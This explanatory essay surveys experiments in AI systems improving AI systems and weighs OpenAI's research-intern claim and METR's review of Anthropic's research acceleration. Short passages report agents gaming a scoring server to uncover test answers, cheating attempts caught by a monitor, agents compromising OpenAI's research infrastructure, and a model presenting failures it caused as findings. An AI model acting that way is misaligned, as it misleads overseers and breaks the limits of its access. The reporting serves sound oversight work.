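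Knowing how to program mattered surprisingly little. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other occupations. An agent can evidently supply much of the programming skill that a lawyer or a manager lacks, but it is less able to supply an understanding of the problem, which is also where the models fell short on Epoch AI's research tasks.

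Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. It considers the prices too rough to take literally, but the increase suggests that people were giving Claude more substantial work.

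Claude's share of the planning is weak evidence of agency in the strong sense, because Claude was usually working towards something a person had asked for, even when it chose the approach and decided what counted as finished. In 2026 agents also took actions that nobody had requested. Developers disagree about whether this shows that the agents have goals of their own or that they pursue the goals people give them too persistently.

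## Experiments in which AI systems improved AI systems

People can ask an agent to improve an AI system. Researchers have published many experiments of this kind, with very different aims, under names such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves and how much of the improvement loop runs without people.

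An AI system has three parts that an agent could improve.

| Part | What it is | How a gain could help with the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | the tools, memory and instructions around a model | The same model gets more done, including when it edits its own scaffold. |
| Training and running code | the programs that train a model and run it afterwards | The next model costs less to train, or gets more training for the same money. |
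| Weights | the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do | The model itself becomes more capable. |

People usually still supply the goal, the scoring method and the compute. Designing the scoring method can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system to valid solutions.

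The process is recursive only if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Suppose an agent raises a score by one point a week. After ten weeks it has gained ten points, or probably fewer, because the easy improvements run out. If each improvement also makes the agent 10% more productive, the total is about 16 points. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by repeating the experiment with an improver that never changes.

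### Faster training code

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, improves programs that a computer can score automatically. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
2. The system picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
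3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones.
4. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

One target was a kernel (a small, heavily used program) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size. It could change only how the kernel divided the work, so it couldn't make the arithmetic incorrect. The team used half of a set of real matrix shapes for the search and held back the other half to test the resulting rule.

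The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because a kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the original training time. The search took days. Engineers would have needed several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve also found a job-scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

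Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so there is a feedback loop. But finishing training sooner doesn't make a model a better programmer. Google could use the saved time for more training, which would help slightly. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. If Google found another 1% saving every six months for five years, training time would fall by less than 10%.

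AlphaEvolve's developers suggest training the next Gemini to do unaided what the current one can do only inside AlphaEvolve. This would be a stronger kind of feedback because it would change the model's weights. AlphaEvolve works better with better models, so its next version should benefit, but the developers left this training for future work. Google has meanwhile extended the slower kind of feedback. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, the company regularly uses the system to optimise the design of its next AI chips, which often take years to design.

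Karpathy's autoresearch, from early 2026, is a much smaller version of the same idea that runs on a single graphics processor. As Spokes Wiki's *autoresearch* explains, a person writes instructions in one file, and the agent may edit only one other file, which contains the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The agent keeps a change if it improves the score, discards it otherwise, and then tries another.

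Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35 (Fortune, 2026). A change that helps in the first five minutes of training might be useless in a longer run, so he also applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. According to adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, the record for training a model to the level of GPT-2 with Karpathy's software was 2.02 hours before autoresearch beat it. An 11% cut would bring that time to about 1.8 hours.

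The agent was no better at research after those two days. It ran on a large commercial model, and the model it improved was far too small to replace that one. For the changes to improve the agent itself, they would have to work on the large model, and its developer would have to adopt them.

### Why 52 times faster is not 52 times faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model a similar test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

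Anthropic itself warns against reading the 52 as a real training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. To use invented percentages, if the starting code uses 1% of a chip's capacity, making it 52 times faster brings that to 52%. A company's real training code, which engineers have already spent years tuning, might use 40%, so even perfect code could be only 2.5 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 23% is a much better guide to what such work adds to a real training run, because experts had already optimised the kernel it improved.

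The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start with the same code. Less than a year after Opus 4, Mythos Preview achieved a speedup about 17 times as large. Anthropic concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at this kind of optimisation. That is probably right for what can be done in a working day, but the human figure gives only the time needed to reach a fourfold speedup, so it doesn't show how much a specialist could speed up the code in a month.

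The test measures a skill useful for building models, which people at Anthropic can apply to real training code. But it doesn't test recursive self-improvement. Claude's score rose because Anthropic released better models, and the faster code that one Claude model writes in the test doesn't train the next one.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The most direct test of recursion is the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the company Sakana AI and elsewhere. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had their system try each change and measure the result.

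They started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights never changed. Each round went like this:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of working agents. Agents with high scores were more likely to be chosen, and those that already had many working children were less likely.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement to the agent.
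3. The parent edited its own code to add the improvement, producing a child.
4. The child tried ten coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and tried 50 more. The most promising agents went on to a total of 200.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. These tasks require fixes to real software, which are then checked by running tests. Some improvements were ordinary. The original editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file, while a later version could show selected lines and replace a single phrase. The agents also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

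Zhang and colleagues then ran the experiment with parts of the system switched off. Polyglot, a second benchmark, has tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% | 51.3% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23% | 14% | 32.5% |

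The second row is the control for recursion, in which the original agent did all the editing. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so about two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain didn't require recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents. The last column also supports this, since about 41 of 80 attempts produced a working child in the full system, compared with 26 in the control.

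Recursion can also make an agent worse. Without the archive, an agent that had damaged itself still had to make the next change, and the score rose by only three points in 80 rounds.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 11 points. First, the runs had the same number of rounds but not the same budget. The full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the other two cost about $10,000 each. Some of the difference arises because a more successful run produces more working children, and testing each one on 60 tasks costs about $350. Second, the search chose its winners using the same tasks on which it reports their scores. On Polyglot, the winning agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, and the SWE-bench score may be inflated in the same way.

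Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they moved the finished scaffold to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose from 19% for the original scaffold to 59.5% for the improved one, a bigger gain than with the model used in the search. But the scaffold that the system had developed for Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The system had probably learned, in part, to work around the weaknesses of one model.

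People also chose the benchmarks, the models and the rule for picking parents in advance, and the agents couldn't change them. The system also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at making improvements. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper, found that coding scores and the ability to improve don't match well, and proposed judging an agent by how its descendants score. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to make modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

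### AIDE² and two years of human tuning

In July 2026 the startup Weco published what it called the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. Its research agent, AIDE, writes many versions of a machine-learning program, tests them and builds on the best ones. In AIDE², the part that improves is again the scaffold. According to AI Engineer, an outer agent rewrites the inner research agent and keeps a new version if it does better within a fixed evaluation budget.

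According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system spent eight days rewriting its research agent without human help, and the result beat a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for two years. This is impressive as automated engineering, but it also suggests that the experts' scaffold was far from the best possible.

But beating people at tuning an agent isn't recursion, because a better inner agent doesn't by itself improve the outer agent that rewrites it. To demonstrate recursion, Weco would have to put the improved agent in charge of the outer loop and show that it finds further improvements faster than the original did. Zhang and colleagues made that kind of comparison more than a year earlier, so the claim to be "first" is hard to defend.

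Weco's chief executive, Jiang (2026), said in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that the human "moved up the stack, not out of it", and that the judgment to design a good evaluation was becoming more valuable.

### Agents that study how to train a stronger model

In all the experiments described so far, the agents were trying to make something faster or raise a coding or prediction score. In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave agents the open research problem of whether a strong student can become better than its weak teacher's mistakes would suggest. People will be in the weak teacher's position if they one day have to train AI that is more capable than they are.

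Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a very small language model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The teacher labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the student learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

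The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 64.6% would have recovered 23% of the gap between them, and one at 79.4% would have recovered 97%.

In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings and reached 97% in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

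Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This recovered 68% of the gap. Other ideas were much stranger, and several worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

Anthropic wrote that people's only meaningful role was setting the direction, but that role was substantial. People chose a problem with a single objective score, which is rare in safety research, and built the datasets and the scoring server. They also gave each agent a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

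The comparison with the two researchers is also uneven. They tuned known methods for a week, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents abused this by changing their answer to one test question and resubmitting to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest trial and error against the test data can inflate a score.

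Results on new data are therefore more informative than the 97%. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding, still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had recovered 78% of the gap, while another had recovered 93%. The researchers tried only one simple way of extracting the larger model's preferences and suspect that a better one might have worked. The failure is therefore weak evidence that none of the methods will transfer, but the experiment improved only a small model, not a production one.

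The small model also had no part in the research, so it couldn't help with the next improvement. Anthropic hopes for an indirect kind of recursion, in which agents find general methods for supervising stronger models and the company uses those methods to train better research agents, including for problems without a clear score.

### Training a production model

In a later experiment that came closer to that, an agent changed the weights of a very large model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before it had received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 repeatedly searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, trained the model and tested it.

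In 60 hours, Claude tried more than 50 solutions. The best, which used just over 2,000 training examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. People again supplied the benchmarks and the rules, one of which banned copying Claude's own behaviour directly into the other model. In the wider study, which mostly used smaller models, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

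The experiment shows that a weaker model can do useful training work on a stronger one, which is an important step in any process where AI builds its successors. But Claude was training Opus 4.8 to be safer rather than better at research, and Anthropic didn't use the retrained model to carry out the next round. Anthropic also didn't test whether the safety gains would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a model would normally go through before it could take over as the researcher.

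## OpenAI's automated research intern of September 2026

In experiments like these, people pick a problem that suits the agents. In September 2026 OpenAI made a broader claim, about the everyday work of its own researchers. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set less than a year earlier with that month as the deadline.

### The goal and the definition

OpenAI announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company was planning for AI research interns "that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, and wanted a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman called both dates "plausible" but said OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In a post on X, he added that the intern would run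 on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models.

Pachocki was more specific the following spring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he described the intern as a system that could take over tasks that a person would need a few days to do. In a podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. A person might give an intern a particular idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He didn't expect any system that year to handle an instruction like "Go improve model capability".

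OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The original goal described an effect on research, but the definition covers only the kind of task an agent can do. An agent could meet the definition without speeding up research, for example if people had to spend three days directing it through a three-day task. The word "including" also sets a low bar, because a system that only occasionally managed a task of several days would qualify. OpenAI set no minimum success rate and no limit on human help.

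In OpenAI's favour, a task that takes "a skilled researcher" a few days is harder than one that takes "a person" a few days, and an intern is expected to need direction. Six months before the deadline, Pachocki had already talked about tasks that take a few days, so the company didn't invent an easier test at the last minute.

### Three workdays of running time

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the figure that got the most attention. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the people had worked.

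An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that the ratio means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, added up across agents that may run simultaneously, including agents that other agents started. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the ratio as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people work, but running time is an input and can triple while output barely changes.

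A hypothetical team of 12 researchers works a combined 96 hours a day. Each day the team gives agents 24 tasks, and one agent spends four hours on each. The agents always solve eight of the tasks, never solve another eight, and have a 50% chance of solving each of the other eight. (METR found roughly this pattern when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks near its time horizon.) The team then starts running three agents on every task and keeping the best result.

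| Per day | One agent per task | Three agents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 96 | 96 |
| Agent hours | 96 | 288 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks solved, on average | 12 | 15 |
| Solutions the team has the computing power to test at full scale | 12 | 12 |

The extra agents help only with the eight uncertain tasks, where three attempts raise the chance of success from 1/2 to 7/8. Tripling the ratio therefore raises the number of solved tasks by 25%. If the team has computing power for only 12 large tests a day, the amount of finished research doesn't rise.

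The ratio can also fall when agents get better. If a new model solved the same 15 tasks in half the time, the team's ratio would drop from 3 to 1.5. Since agents often work faster than people, they could in principle do much more than three days of human work in 24.8 hours of running time. The ratio shows how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but it can't be converted into a speedup.

### Spending, experiments and requests for help

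By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. In *Research acceleration*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, with most of the increase coming after late July. He guesses that staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra at that point. If so, some of the increase may come from using a more expensive model rather than from doing more work. The dollar amounts are also based on customer prices, and Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that OpenAI's own costs are unknown.

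Use is very uneven. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000 a day. If both figures cover the same people, the top tenth of researchers use more than twice as much as the lower half combined. These heavy users probably raise the average of 3.1 agent-workdays a lot, and the typical researcher's ratio may be considerably lower.

OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. That figure rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and researchers with more computing power can run more experiments with or without agents. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would need to compare researchers who had the same computing power but used agents to different degrees.

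More experiments don't always mean more progress towards better models, either. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. From then until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to necessary runs meant to test safety and security improvements, rather than to make the models more capable.

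A less prominent figure may be better evidence that agents help. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those requests. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, though Kahn wrote that several had stopped. People who need to fix a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking colleagues unless they can get an answer elsewhere. The decline therefore supports the claim that agents are good at troubleshooting, but it is weak evidence about how well they do research tasks that take days.

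### What the agents work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using the list of AI research tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating results.

Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Coding for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, but technical help and monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of their work.

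OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates planning. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of words. Planning's small share probably still reflects who makes the decisions, because OpenAI says separately that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

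### Success rates and human help

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition is how often agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that were estimated to take a human four to eight hours. These hours refer to human working time, as in METR's time horizon, though Kahn described them as the time agents took.

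Eight hours is one working day, but the definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so longer tasks should need more help. We can crudely model a three-day task as three one-day tasks in a row. If agents complete fewer than half of the successful one-day tasks without help, they would complete fewer than one in eight of the three-day ones without help.

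The definition allows human direction, so these interventions don't disprove the claim, but they make it hard to tell what the agent contributed. An intervention might be a one-word answer to a question or the idea that solved the problem, and either one adds one to the count.

The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier labelled uncertain. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 50 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The published rate would be 50/70, or 71%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The unclear cases probably include many of the more open-ended tasks, where it is harder to tell whether the agent did what the researcher wanted.

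Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise as they learn what agents are good at, even if the agents don't improve. But OpenAI found that researchers handed over increasingly complex work over the year, which would push the rate down. The rate rose anyway, which is some evidence that the agents got better.

### Who graded the claim

OpenAI gives many of these caveats itself. It calls its measurements preliminary and says the overall pace of progress probably won't match the growth in its figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly slow down the rest. In its statistics, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

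Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and announced the result, and that nobody outside the company can check them. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate. But a company that grades itself can mislead people with accurate figures, by choosing which measurements to publish or, if the goal was vague, by settling on a meaning once it knows what its system can do. OpenAI did publish the unflattering figure about interventions, which makes it less likely that the company picked only its best results. Anthropic's comparable figures are also self-reported.

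In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That choice is a sensible test of the model, but Brown works for the company that makes it.

Outside evidence is mixed. The reports that models have finished tasks that take a person a work week make OpenAI's claim believable under its narrow definition. But in Epoch AI's October tests, GPT-6 Astra presented failures it had caused as a finding, which could mislead a supervisor who didn't check.

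OpenAI has probably met its September definition, which requires a system to complete only some multi-day tasks, with help. It is much less certain that it met the October goal of meaningfully accelerating its researchers. The company says its findings are consistent with many staff members' impressions, but METR's first trial showed that developers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

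### What an outside check would have needed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 kinds of measurement for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. They include randomised comparisons of people and AI, records of how researchers spend their time, and the number of researchers a company employs. Chan and colleagues recommend using several together, because no single one tracks automation perfectly. They also suggest that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or government officials, who could check them without making them public.

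To test the research intern, an auditor would have needed a pass mark set before September, such as success on half of all three-day tasks. The auditor would then draw a random sample of tasks from OpenAI's records, including abandoned and uncertain ones, and give the results to experts who didn't know whether an agent or a person had done the work. For comparison, human interns could do some of the same tasks with the same supervision.

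The auditor would also need to know how much time researchers spent giving instructions, stepping in and checking the results. Suppose a task would take a researcher 24 working hours, and supervising an agent on it takes five. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

- If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the task takes the researcher 5 + 0.4 × 24 = 14.6 hours on average, a saving of 39%.
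- If it succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 21.8 hours, a saving of 9%.
- If it succeeds less than about 21% of the time, the researcher would save time by not using it.

All three agents would satisfy OpenAI's definition if they sometimes succeeded at tasks of this length. Only the first would be likely to speed up research noticeably, and OpenAI's published figures don't include supervision time, which is needed to tell the three apart.

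Gear Live suggests a simpler test: watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Outsiders can do this, but more computing power could also speed up releases, and safety measures could delay them even if research got faster. That summer, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

### What would count in March 2028

OpenAI has described its next milestone in several ways. In the 2025 livestream, Pachocki spoke of a fully automated researcher that could deliver larger projects on its own. Altman said it was more useful to set this goal and "define what that means" than to seek a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. In March 2026, The Decoder described the planned researcher as a system of multiple agents that can independently tackle complex problems in fields such as mathematics, physics and biology. In September, OpenAI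 wrote that it aimed to build an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend).

A system could easily meet the September description but not the other two. Unless OpenAI chooses one of the three before the deadline, people will have the same argument in 2028 about a much more important claim.

Pachocki's distinction between an intern and a researcher suggests a better test. A researcher should be able to take a vague instruction, such as "improve model capability", and work on it for months, choosing experiments and dropping unproductive ones. OpenAI could give its system and a team of people the same broad question and the same computing power, and have outside experts judge the results blind. The experts would also need to check that any improvement holds for larger models. That remained unclear for the methods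 that Anthropic's automated researchers found.

Agents would also have to make many more of the decisions than they do now. Pachocki said in the spring that he was looking for insights that would intrigue him if they came from someone on his team. By then, OpenAI's internal models had produced some minor but impactful ideas, which he considered very small compared with what he expected later.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. He also wants third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards. If OpenAI has no automated researcher in 2028, auditors with the access needed to enforce those standards could also check whether the reason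 was caution or the limits of the technology.

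## Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic

Nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim to have built a research intern, but Anthropic let staff from METR spend eleven weeks with its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, says that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

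### A threshold of two

A doubling matters because Anthropic has written it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Under this policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
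2. The cause is plausibly AI automating AI R&D, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This threshold is more precise than most milestone claims because it gives a number and a cause. People could still dispute which earlier period counts as "sustained", and "plausibly" requires much less than proof. The threshold also covers only the pace of progress, so Anthropic could cross it while people still made every important decision, which would be far short of recursive self-improvement.

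In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That wording commits it to very little, and a company selling shares has good reason to mention every serious risk. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

### What Anthropic measured itself

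Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development in September 2026. Leading must mean more than writing the code, because Claude was already writing over 80% of the merged code in May. But it can't mean doing the most important work alone, because METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

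Claude leading 26% of the work would not by itself double the pace of research. If that figure is a share of working time, and people spent no time on the work Claude led, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). Most of a doubling would have to come from Claude helping with work that people still led.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment, in the experiment mentioned earlier where a Claude judge compared the model's suggested next steps with the human researcher's. The judge preferred the model's suggestion about 20% of the time when the researcher's choice was strong, and 64% of the time in the 129 cases where the researcher's choice was weak.

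The 64% is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only cases where the person had already gone wrong. Another competent researcher would probably have beaten many of the same choices. If every human choice were either weak or strong in this sense, the model would choose better overall only if more than about two-thirds were weak (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.5). Claude could still be very useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when its suggestion was better.

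Anthropic has also estimated the overall speed-up several times this year, and its estimates have risen gradually towards 2x. In the documentation for Mythos, it put the effect of AI on its research and development "well short of" 2x, according to a July note by Thomas Kwa at METR (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was at least 1.5x by the time Opus 5.5 came out in September.

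### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has reviewed the claims about automated research in two of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out the company's case that its models are safe enough. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

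A more basic problem was the argument's focus on full automation. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it, and that this might be dangerous too. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, changed its mind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

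*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which described the acceleration from AI differently. The public version described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. The private version gave Anthropic's central estimate, which was just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

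METR reviewed this report as part of its November assessment and calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because no one can measure the pace of research to within 2%. The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore has no practical meaning, though it determines which side of the threshold the company is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

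### The terms of METR's access

For the November assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and saw forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

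METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

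Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR didn't endorse the company's reasoning, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Criticising redactions could also lead companies to deny it access in future, which gives it a reason to be polite.

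### How benchmark scores become a pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to put all models and benchmarks on one scale. Nobody can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 using a single test, because researchers rarely run every benchmark on every model and old benchmarks become too easy.

It does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

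score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*·(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. METR's curve for the time horizon has the same shape, but there the difficulty comes from how long people take, while here it comes entirely from how well models do.

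According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines this data with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap little, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

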